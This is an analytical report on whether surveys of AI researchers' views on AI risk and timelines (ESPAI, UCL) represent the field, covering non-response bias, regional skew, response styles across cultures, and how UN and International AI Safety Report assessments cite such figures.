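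Employers' attitudes probably influenced who signed the letter and who gave their name. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, which Anthropic's chief executive also signed. About 24% of signatories on the July list were anonymous. Earlier that year, Google and OpenAI staff had signed a letter urging their own employers to refuse certain military uses of AI. About half of its more than 450 signatories stayed anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. The letters involved different subjects and companies, but the comparison fits the idea that employees are more willing to speak openly when their managers agree with them.

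Individual employees sometimes give probabilities. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, noted that this was close to the ESPAI 2022 median of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control. But the ESPAI question had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is more pessimistic.

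Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. A survey could test this, but it would need answers from ordinary employees who have never posted about the subject, because people who resign in protest or comment publicly are likely to hold stronger views than those who keep quiet. The same problem affects older accounts, such as *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), which described a government-commissioned report on worried staff.

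### Why company staff are hard to survey

Frontier researchers know things that their employers want to keep secret, such as the abilities of unreleased models. They may therefore find it difficult to say honestly when AI will reach some milestone without revealing confidential information. Some will refuse to answer, and others may give a forecast based only on public knowledge, which leaves out the inside knowledge that made them worth asking. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers' voices could become harder to hear as AI research moves into companies with an interest in secrecy.

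Employers have also had financial power over what people say. The Information reported that, until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. A former employee who signed a similar agreement elsewhere might be reluctant to answer even an anonymous survey.

People who contact staff can face pressure as well. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees who raise concerns, ran a campaign about whistleblowing at AI companies and received a cease-and-desist letter from one of them. AIWI also found, in interviews for its *Call on AI companies* to publish their whistleblowing policies, that many current and former staff did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. Staff who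 distrust that system may also doubt an outsider's promise of confidentiality.

AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core questions take five minutes, and respondents can skip any of them, including the one about their employer. AIWI advises respondents to use a personal device on a private network, and says it does not record IP addresses.

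This protection makes it hard to check that respondents work at these companies. AIWI plans to use controlled entry points, look for inconsistent answers, and ask about trivial details only insiders would know. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says it will monitor "metadata on survey completion", and this inconsistency could put off the most cautious employees. If respondents leave out their employer, AIWI cannot tell whether one company dominates the sample. The questions cover what stops staff from raising concerns and how companies handle those concerns, so AIWI's promised report may help explain why some stay silent, without measuring how dangerous they think AI is.

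Financial interest is harder to correct for because it can bias answers in either direction. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations that could exceed $1 trillion each. Employees who own shares benefit if investors expect very capable AI, which gives them a reason to forecast rapid progress. Some of the more sceptical participants told Field and colleagues that companies had an incentive to exaggerate for this reason. But employees may also want to play down dangers that could bring lawsuits or strict regulation. An analyst adjusting employees' risk estimates would have to guess which motive was stronger. Former employees may also be biased, since many may still own shares, and those who left over safety probably hold unusually strong views.

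## Whether the skew changes the results

ESPAI's 2023 sample underrepresented people who studied in Asia, industry researchers and highly cited authors. Grace and colleagues broke down some of the answers by group, so readers can check whether these groups hold different opinions from the rest. The respondents' forecasts date from October 2023 and are too old to use as predictions, but they can still be used to compare the groups.

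### Opinion by region and employer

Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They also gave a higher probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment, with a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. The median was 5% both for respondents in academia and for those in industry.

For a second question, respondents assumed that HLMI will exist and divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The table gives each group's median for each outcome, and these medians need not add up to 100.

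| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Studied in North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Studied elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |
| Industry | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Academia | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

Every group gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, for which the survey's example was human extinction. The Asian-educated respondents look slightly more hopeful than the others on this question, so "more worried" is too simple a description of them.

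The gap between 10% and 5% on the extinction question may also be smaller than it looks, because a small change in opinion can move a median from one round number to another. Of the 1,321 people who saw the most general version of the question, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. (The paper says "greater than 10%" in one place, but its abstract and a figure say at least 10%.) The overall median was 5%, but it would have been 10% if another 3% of respondents had answered 10% or more. If 50% of the Asian-educated respondents and 45% of the others had answered 10% or more, the two medians would be 10% and 5%. The true difference could be larger, but the paper does not give these shares by region.

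Correcting for the other missing groups would change little. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents. Industry and academia had the same median, so giving industry answers more weight would probably leave the overall median at 5%. The paper does not separate frontier AI companies from the rest of industry, so this result is little evidence about them.

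### The regional gap in 2016

The regional difference appeared in the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Respondents who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. For China and the United States alone, the figures were 28 and 76 years. The difference remained after adjusting for gender, citations, seniority and question wording. In that analysis, the North American group's forecasts were about 2.9 times as long as the Asian group's, and the European group's were about 1.7 times as long.

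The gap depended heavily on the question. Respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America both expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers in about ten years. For surgeons, the Asian-educated group said 31 years and the North American-educated group 41. For AI researchers, respondents educated in Europe gave the shortest estimate, 80 years, compared with 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. General optimism about technology among Asian-educated respondents would not produce this pattern.

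In 2022 and 2023, people who studied in Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner than North Americans did. It is hard to say how far the gap has narrowed, because the 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America, while the 11-year gap in 2023 was between Asia and all other regions combined.

### Correcting for the missing Asian-educated respondents

The published figures allow a rough correction of the 2023 forecast. People who studied in Asia were 38.8% of the respondents whose region of study is known, and about 46.2% of those invited if they replied at 84% of the average rate. Weighting the sample to match would raise their share by 7.4 percentage points. Since their forecasts were 11 years earlier, the overall forecast would move earlier by about

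11 × 0.074 = 0.8 years

The year in which HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible would change from 2047 to about 2046.

This calculation is approximate. The 84% is uncertain and may not apply to people who studied in Asia. If their true rate were 70%, the forecast would move by 1.8 years. The calculation also treats the overall date as a simple average of the groups' dates, whereas Grace and colleagues averaged whole probability curves and read the date from the result. It also assumes that Asian-educated people who did not reply think like those who did.

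None of these is likely to make the correction large. Even if 70% of the people the survey is meant to describe had studied in Asia, the date would move by only 3.4 years. The survey's wording had a far larger effect. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

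The same correction would probably leave the median estimate for extinction at 5%. To raise the median to 10%, adding 7.4 percentage points to the Asian-educated share of respondents would have to lift the share answering at least 10% from 47% to 50%. That would happen only if the share giving such answers were about 41 points higher among Asian-educated respondents than among the others, for example 72% compared with 31%.

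The shortage of Asian-educated respondents made AI researchers at these venues look slightly less concerned than they were. AI Impacts notes that critics of the survey usually suspect the opposite bias.

### Researchers who were never on the list

Weighting uses Asian-educated respondents to represent others educated in Asia. This is reasonable for authors who ignored their invitation, but much less reasonable for an engineer in Shenzhen who has never published at any of the six venues. Dreksler and colleagues' survey of the same population suggests that many of the Asian-educated authors live abroad. Those who do have chosen international careers in AI research, and may expect more from the technology than people who stayed in their home countries or who work on ordinary applications.

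There are hints that researchers in China differ from the Asian-educated authors in the surveys. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew Chinese research communities described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Several participants described similar scepticism in Europe, especially in Germany and the United Kingdom, and one contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". These are second-hand impressions from a small study, and the paper describes its international evidence as speculative. But if they are right, giving more weight to Asian-educated authors to represent researchers in China would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

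Other evidence suggests that some groups missing from the list think much like the people on it. In 2017 Toby Walsh put a nearly identical HLMI question to specialists in AI and robotics. According to Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 survey, their median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 and 2065, compared with 2057 for the published machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on any major issue between researchers in Britain, who were over-represented, and the others. But all these people had either published research or belonged to established expert communities, so the comparisons do not cover the groups that are hardest to reach.

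The coverage formula shows how much the missing people could matter. With W again as the missing share of the target population, and A and B as the shares who hold a view on and off the frame,

true share = A − W × (A − B)

Of the survey's respondents, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. If that figure is accurate for everyone on the sampling frame, and half the target population is off the frame, the true share is the average of 47% and the share among the missing half. That average is 33.5% if 20% of the missing people would give at least 10%, and 53.5% if 60% would.

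The missing share may be more than half. UCL's list had more than seven times as many names as ESPAI's, although it also covered more years. If the target population is everyone who writes AI papers, ESPAI's sampling frame could be missing 85% of them.

| Share of the target population off the frame | True share if 20% of the missing agree | True share if 60% of the missing agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.5% | 53.5% |
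| 85% | 24% | 58% |

Because the larger share is missing, the result depends mostly on a number nobody has measured. Readers who care only about authors at the six venues can ignore this problem, since for that population W is close to the share of authors without a working email address.

### How much the non-respondents could change the result

Non-response creates uncertainty even about the people on the list, but the limits of that uncertainty can be calculated without assuming anything about those who didn't reply. If 15% of the people invited reply, and 47% of those who reply give at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, then 0.15 × 0.47, or 7%, of everyone invited are known to hold this view. The true share is between 7%, if none of the other 85% agree, and 92%, if all of them do. The median estimate across everyone invited could in theory be anything from 0%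 to 100%, because more than half of the answers are missing.

AI Impacts considers a large bias implausible for several reasons. One is that the invitation was vague and few people dropped out, so few could have refused because of the questions on risk. The 492 people who opened the survey without answering anything could see only its first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Even if all 492 would have given a probability below 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall only from 47% to 40%. AI Impacts also calculates that if the least worried 5% had dropped out, and the least worried 5% of those remaining had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%.

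This is a good argument about people who opened the survey, but about 15,200 people with working addresses never did. They could still have recognised the organisers or remembered the publicity from earlier years. Hiding the subject was worthwhile, since people who join a sample out of interest in the subject can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard who answered a version of ESPAI's extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range. Self-selection does not explain the whole difference, because the question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

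AI Impacts also points out that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%. This is strong evidence that the 5% figure does not depend on committed worriers, since the median is the same without them. However, the comparison does not correct for sceptics who declined to take part, such as Thomas Dietterich, because they would be missing from both the subgroup and the whole sample.

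One table in Grace and colleagues' paper seems to show a much stronger link between thought and worry. In it, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the paper also reports a median answer of 5% to the same question among people who had thought more. The median would be above 10% if 71% of that group had answered above 10%, so the table probably contains an error.

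A small informal poll by the lead author suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had not taken part because of their opinions, though she thought this figure too high. If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would all have given a low probability, and the rest resembled those who replied, the share giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment would fall from 47% to 43%. On a separate question about extremely bad outcomes, the share answering 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, leaving the median at 5%. If 16% of non-respondents were sceptics, that share would fall to 50%, and any more would push the median below 5%.

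Commenters on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a forum post about the results, also disputed the size of the bias. One noted that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%, and argued that unconcerned researchers were less likely to have opened the survey. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the likely size of the bias was what mattered. He found it implausible that worried people were three times as likely to respond, since the invitation was about "progress in AI". Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most, and he thought a similar figure reasonable for differences of opinion.

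In the sample, 47 people gave at least a 10% chance for every 53 who gave less. If the first group was 1.5 times as likely to respond to the survey as the second, the ratio among everyone invited is 31 to 53, and the share giving at least 10% is 37%. If the second group was 1.5 times as likely to respond, the share is 57%. Even if the first group was three times as likely to respond, the share is 23%, which is still a substantial minority.

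The 5% median is less secure. If researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more were 1.5 times as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be about 48%, and the median would fall below 5%. Bias of this size, which Christiano considered normal, could therefore change the survey's most quoted figure, though perhaps only to 3% or 4%. Nobody knows whether opinions affected response rates this much, because the organisers compared respondents and non-respondents by their public profiles, which do not record their views on extinction.

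### A different question, and a different impression

In the UCL survey, 3.4% of the 3,718 people who wrote down their main worry about AI mentioned existential risk. Karanam reports that the proportion was about the same among academic and industry respondents, so neither survey's main result on extreme risk depends much on the balance between the two groups.

The 3.4% leaves out some respondents whose main worry was losing control of AI. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI follows human values and instructions. Separate categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The five categories together account for at most 12% of answers, and probably less, because one answer could be in up to three categories. Respondents' main worries differed more by their opinions about artificial general intelligence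 (AGI) than by their employers. Among those who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

Question wording can matter more than the make-up of the sample. Among ESPAI respondents, the share who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 47% on the general question, 51% when the question specified that humans had failed to control AI, and 41% when it set a limit of 100 years. The survey assigned these versions at random, so differences between respondents could explain the gaps only by chance. Oddly, the share was higher on the question about failing to control AI than on the general question, although failing to control AI is only one way it could cause such an outcome.

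### Whether the same answer means the same thing everywhere

Comparing regions also requires measurement equivalence, which means that people across languages and cultures understand a question and use its scale in the same way. Without it, two groups with the same opinion can give different answers. Better recruitment would not fix this, and recruiting from more countries could make it worse.

Psychologists have found that, whatever the question, some people tend to agree with statements (acquiescence) and others tend to choose the ends or the middle of a scale. *Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity* studied over 500 people from Western, South Asian, East Asian and South-East Asian backgrounds. Cultural background explained 11% of the variation in acquiescence and 9% of the variation in choosing extreme answers. Most of the variation was between people in the same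 group, but the differences between groups were still large enough to distort a comparison.

Acquiescence also varies between neighbouring countries. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European attitudes to family and gender, cites research that found more of it in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Suppose that 40% of researchers in each of two countries think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. If a tenth of those who disagree in one country tick "agree" out of habit, the survey will report 46% agreement in that country and 40% in the other. Readers could easily mistake that six-point error for a regional difference in concern.

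It is hard to predict how response styles will bias a country's answers. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* links collectivist cultures to acquiescence, but also to both extreme and middle answers. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* notes that Americans may choose the end points of agreement scales more often than people in some other countries. A broad label such as "Asian" or "Western" is therefore a poor basis for adjusting answers.

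Some evidence, however, suggests that response style doesn't explain every difference between countries. *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample* compared Chinese and Western scores on several psychological questionnaires to see whether the Chinese participants agreed more with everything. A general habit of agreeing should have raised all their scores, but they scored higher on some questionnaires, such as reactive aggression, and lower on others, such as depression and proactive aggression. The comparison is rough because the Western scores came from separate published studies.

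Analysts can try to remove response styles by subtracting each culture's average across all questions, as the study of authenticity did. This would be risky in a survey about AI, because if researchers in one country really are more worried about every danger, the adjustment would remove that difference along with any habit of ticking high numbers.

Asking for a probability avoids differences in how people read "likely" or "strongly agree". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses words such as "unlikely" for particular ranges of probability in its reports, but research found that readers in many countries took these words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, adding numbers to the words improved understanding in every country and brought readers' interpretations closer together across languages. The readers were members of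 the public interpreting probabilities rather than giving their own. AI researchers may do better, but ESPAI's question about future AI systems used the format that worked best with those readers, offering word-and-number options such as "even chance (40–60%)".

Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave nearly a million times lower estimates of existential risk from AI when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that ESPAI's respondents wrote 5% when they meant something tiny, since a person who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. That is a reasonable defence of the overall median, but it does not show that people educated in different countries use 5% and 10% in the same way.

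Differences in how respondents use numbers could explain part of ESPAI's regional gap. The Asian-educated respondents gave a higher median than the others when they could write any probability of extinction, but the same median for "extremely bad" when their answers had to add up to 100. A habit of writing higher numbers would produce this pattern, because people cannot raise every answer when the total is fixed. A small real difference would also produce it if it happened to move the median from 5% to 10% on only one question.

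The HLMI forecasts offer a way to test this. Half the respondents gave the probability of HLMI by certain dates, so a habit of writing high numbers would make them appear to expect it sooner. The others gave the number of years until HLMI reached certain probabilities, so the same habit would make them appear to expect it later. If response style caused the 11-year gap, the gap should be large in the first group and small or reversed in the second. If it is similar in both, the respondents probably do disagree about when HLMI will arrive. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so other researchers could make this comparison if the files include respondents' region of study.

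## What a global assessment can claim from these surveys

Governments have jointly commissioned two scientific assessments of AI, one through the United Nations and one through a series of AI summits. If their writers want to say how many researchers are worried about AI, they have to use surveys that mostly cover authors at a few conferences. An official report gives its wording extra authority, so a careless phrase such as "experts worldwide" could soon turn up in ministers' speeches.

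### Who writes the assessments, and how they handle disagreement

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Member states adopted the resolution without a vote. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country.

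The membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reflects political representation, in the sense described earlier, rather than a head count of researchers. According to the panel, its members come from 37 countries. Seven members are from sub-Saharan Africa and two are from China. If seats followed each region's share of English-language AI papers, China would have about 12 and sub-Saharan Africa would have none.

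The list identifies members by nationality, which does not always match the country where they work. Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, is a professor at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

Under the resolution, the task of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to synthesise existing research. The resolution doesn't mention consensus, but the panel describes its task as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". Its first report, published in July 2026, represents "a broad consensus among its members", who need not endorse every point. Agreement among 40 people from 37 countries is worth having, but it doesn't measure what the world's AI researchers think.

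The other assessment, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. The United States, the leading producer of notable AI models, has no nominee on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition.

Americans are well represented among the report's writers. Bengio and colleagues list 34 writers, including the chair. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, is listed under an institution clearly outside Europe and North America. The much more varied advisory panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide which comments to accept.

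The Safety Report also has published rules on disagreement, which the UK government summarizes on its web page about the project, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. Contributors should try to reach a consensus, and the report can note any remaining dissent. The writers can follow these rules without a survey, because they can explain why experts disagree without knowing how many are on each side.

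The two assessments are not independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the Safety Report, which the UN panel cites repeatedly. If both reports later described the same survey as "global expert opinion", their agreement would be only weak evidence that the description was accurate.

### What the 2026 reports take from surveys

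The UN panel's July report cites no survey of researchers' views on how dangerous AI is. It does use experts' opinions on other subjects, but leaves out some of the details.

The clearest case concerns productivity. The main text cites a large forecasting exercise with economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, and says the median forecast was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to American productivity by 2030. But a footnote describes the same 1.2% as the economists' median for total productivity growth. Those are different groups and different quantities, so a government that read only the main text could credit AI with growth that would have happened anyway.

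Elsewhere, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not say in its text that a claim rests on opinion. It writes that shortages of energy and high-quality data are hampering steady progress, citing a study by the AI Alliance Network. Only the reference list explains that the study drew on 21 foresight sessions and 32 interviews, with over 270 AI researchers from 36 countries. The report does not explain how the network chose them. The panel also writes that 88% of "leading AI researchers" are male, without giving a date or defining "leading". One of the two sources for that figure is a 2019 article.

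Bengio and colleagues rely on expert forecasts more openly. They cite the Forecasting Research Institute for predictions about mathematics, electricity use and self-driving cars. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI research would soon speed up enough to fit six years of progress into two. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Giving both figures helps readers see that the answer depends on whom the institute asked. But the passages on mathematics and electricity refer only to "experts" and leave out how many there were, where they worked and how the institute found them.

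The Safety Report describes a disagreement among experts about loss of control but doesn't give the number on each side. It cites six references for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are implausible. Readers can't tell from these citations whether the field is evenly split or whether one side consists of a few prolific writers.

The introduction does claim, without a reference, that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve". This is very likely true, but "most" means a majority of some population, and the introduction does not specify which population or how the majority was established.

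These passages leave a group of "experts" undefined, omit a date, and attribute a median to the wrong group. Those weaknesses are smaller and more ordinary than presenting a survey of conference authors as the world's opinion on AI risk, which neither report does here. The same errors would do more harm if they were made with a figure about extinction.

### A balanced panel with unbalanced evidence

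The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has members from every region, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres describes its *Preliminary Report*, on the report's web page, as independent science "drawn from every region". However, the panel found that evidence on AI's impacts is concentrated in high-income, English-language settings. Economic studies lean towards rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so policies based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

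Two findings in the same report suggest that this matters. In the United States, employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish studies found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The American and Danish studies differ in more than their location, but if results can vary this much between two rich countries, there is little reason to assume that either result applies in Nigeria or Peru.

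Changing who reads a survey of researchers does not fix the geographic skew in its sample. The 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues had one respondent living in Africa. If eight African scientists on a UN panel discuss the results, the data still include only one response from someone living in Africa.

Panel members could add their own knowledge. An Ethiopian or Brazilian member, for example, may know of studies in other languages or notice that a survey question makes little sense in their country. A varied panel is also more likely to object when a draft calls a few conferences "the global research community". But if the report mixes these individual contributions with survey results, readers may assume that the survey covered places it did not.

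The rules on conflicts of interest have a similar gap. The UN General Assembly resolution requires candidates for the panel to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but it has no equivalent rule for the research that the panel cites. This matters for ESPAI because AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that regards AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Critics told Scientific American that the funding could have influenced the questions. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that her colleagues' beliefs about the risk vary more than people think, and that she had written a detailed case against expecting extinction. An assessment that discloses its members' interests could easily name a survey's funders too, though funding does not prove that the questions are biased.

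### The objection to calling it global opinion

Some critics think the surveys do not cover the people they are supposed to describe. Margaret Mitchell made this complaint about ESPAI, pointing out that it left out AI ethics conferences. The UCL team partly agrees, since it built a longer list of authors for its own survey.

"Global expert opinion" is hard to defend as a description of these surveys, because it implies that someone has defined who the experts are and that experts everywhere had a reasonable chance of being asked. People who work on AI in Lagos, Lima or at a secretive company in San Francisco could not take part in ESPAI unless they had a paper at one of its six venues.

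Grace and colleagues could fairly reply that they never claimed to represent a wider group, since their paper's title refers only to "AI authors". Anyone who cites the paper in support of a broader claim is then responsible for that claim.

Anyone who objects to calling a skewed survey global should accept that the same objection applies to the UCL survey, which under-represents China and India, and to the UN advisory body's 2024 poll, which mostly reached people who were not AI researchers. No existing survey qualifies as global, so an assessment that insisted on a global sample would have no survey to cite. It would be more sensible to use the data without calling it global.

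### The case for using the surveys anyway

The ESPAI organisers come closest to arguing that the surveys are good enough. Grace told Scientific American that AI researchers "have an important role in the conversation" about what happens with AI. AI Impacts has argued that its main results hold across the groups it can compare and that a large bias is implausible.

The second argument is fairly strong for the groups in the sample, since reweighting them would probably leave the main result unchanged. But it can't show what absent groups think. Agreement between academics in Toronto and engineers in Seattle, for example, is only weak evidence of what engineers in Shenzhen think.

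If researchers' views matter because they work close to the technology, the survey should concentrate on staff at frontier companies, who are nearest to the most capable systems. ESPAI does not do this. Its respondents know far more about machine learning than the public does, but a person can be very good at training image classifiers without special insight into whether governments could switch off a dangerous system in 2050.

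Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it either. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experts gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. By the time of the UN report in July 2026, the best score was already 88%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This is only one question, and the forecast and the reported score may cover slightly different sets of problems. Still, it was a short-range forecast about a test with correct answers. Estimates of extinction risk have no deadline and no feedback, so there is even less reason to treat them as measurements.

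A global assessment can still use these surveys more modestly, as decent evidence of what the surveyed authors believe. Those beliefs matter to governments whether or not they are accurate. If many of the people who build a technology think it could be catastrophic, a minister will want to know that and hear their reasons.

### The case for giving polls little weight

Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that most respondents were probably not "performing a careful risk analysis", and the survey did not ask them to support their predictions. This objection would apply even if every AI researcher in the world had answered. He would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit. The UCL team also doubts that researchers have special knowledge of the future.

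Dietterich also objected that some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. This is true of the question about long-run outcomes, so its answers should be quoted as conditional on that assumption. Someone who gives such machines a 60% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, is committed to only a 3% chance of that outcome by that route. But the most quoted question, on extinction or similar disempowerment, was about future AI advances in general and did not contain this assumption.

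He also said that almost any result from the conditional questions could support alarming conclusions, which seems too strong. If nearly everyone had answered 0%, newspapers would surely have reported that researchers saw no danger.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that such vague notions distract from urgent problems. A version of the question that did name a mechanism, humans' failure to control AI, drew slightly higher answers, so omitting one probably didn't inflate the results. But van Erven is right that two people who both write 5% may have different events in mind, and an assessment can't examine their reasoning because they didn't record it.

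Grace replied that a survey need not replace other kinds of research, but that there should "definitely" be at least one. This is persuasive if the survey is meant to measure opinion. Suppose a government wants to know whether worry about extinction is confined to a few famous people. It could not learn this from a review of technical evidence, or from the six references and four references in the Safety Report. It could learn this from ESPAI for authors at the survey's six venues, because even after a generous allowance for non-response bias, the share who gave at least a 10% chance is too large to call a fringe.

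Dietterich is right, however, about the more important question of how likely the disaster is. A median of 5% is the middle respondent's answer. Surveying thousands of people, or people from enough countries, does not make it an estimate of the risk, because researchers who have read the same few arguments can all be wrong in the same way.

He is also one of the senior advisers to the Safety Report. This is not inconsistent, because an adviser reads a draft, gives reasons and can be challenged by other advisers, whereas a survey respondent enters a number without explaining or defending it.

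### How the climate panel judges confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has dealt with similar problems since 1988. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected scientific leadership chooses among them, with instructions to seek a range of views, regions and experience. For its sixth assessment, published from 2021 to 2023, the IPCC selected 721 authors and editors from 90 countries. Developing countries and economies in transition supplied 44% of them, up from 37% in the previous round, but these countries have more than four fifths of the world's people. The work is also unpaid, which favours professors with secure posts and well-stocked libraries.

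Even a balanced team of authors would have had patchy evidence. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report divided the inhabited world into 45 regions and assessed whether heavy rainfall had increased in each. For 18 of them, many in Africa and Latin America, it reported that there was too little data or literature to tell. It did not fill these gaps by asking climate scientists for their impressions or by extrapolating from Europe.

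The IPCC, too, sets its confidence levels without polling climate scientists. Under guidance it adopted in 2010, a chapter's authors consider the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the different lines of evidence agree. They then choose one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence, and explain their reasoning. "High confidence" therefore means that the authors judge the evidence to be strong and consistent.

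Confidence ratings rely on authors' judgement, which can be wrong. In 2010 a review by the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, found that IPCC authors had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them. Critics could find the mistake by comparing the ratings with the studies, but there is no similar way to check the median answer in a survey.

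The IPCC sometimes uses experts' estimates where models and observations are insufficient. For its sixth assessment, it considered a structured elicitation in which ice-sheet specialists estimated how much melting ice could raise sea level. It used the estimates for a high-end scenario and labelled the result low confidence. This is perhaps the best precedent for AI, because the specialists had studied the process they were asked about, the organisers weighted them by how well they did on test questions, and the IPCC used the label to warn readers not to rely on the result.

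The comparison with climate science is limited, because climate scientists have physical laws and more than a century of measurements, while nobody has observed an AI system permanently escaping human control. The rating for loss of control would probably be limited evidence and low agreement. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that there is "still insufficient evidence" to determine whether today's capabilities would lead to it. A poll cannot raise that rating, because respondents have no more evidence than the people writing the assessment.

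Some strong claims about AI risk can be made without survey evidence. When the UN panel presented its report, Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to the United Nations (2026). Whether he is right depends on whether anyone can produce such a guarantee, not on how many researchers share his concern.

### Four ways to report one figure

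The table lists different wordings of the best-known result of ESPAI 2023, starting with one close to the headlines of January 2024 and ending with one that an assessment could defend.

| Wording | What is wrong or missing | Does the evidence allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts worldwide believe there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity." | The survey did not cover experts worldwide. The respondents did not share one belief, and the question included outcomes short of extinction. | No |
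| "Half of AI researchers think there is at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." | The outcome and the spread of opinion are now right, but the sentence still covers all AI researchers. | No |
| "In a 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues, half of those asked put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI at 5% or more." | It leaves out the response rate and the groups with few respondents. | Yes, in a summary that links to the details |
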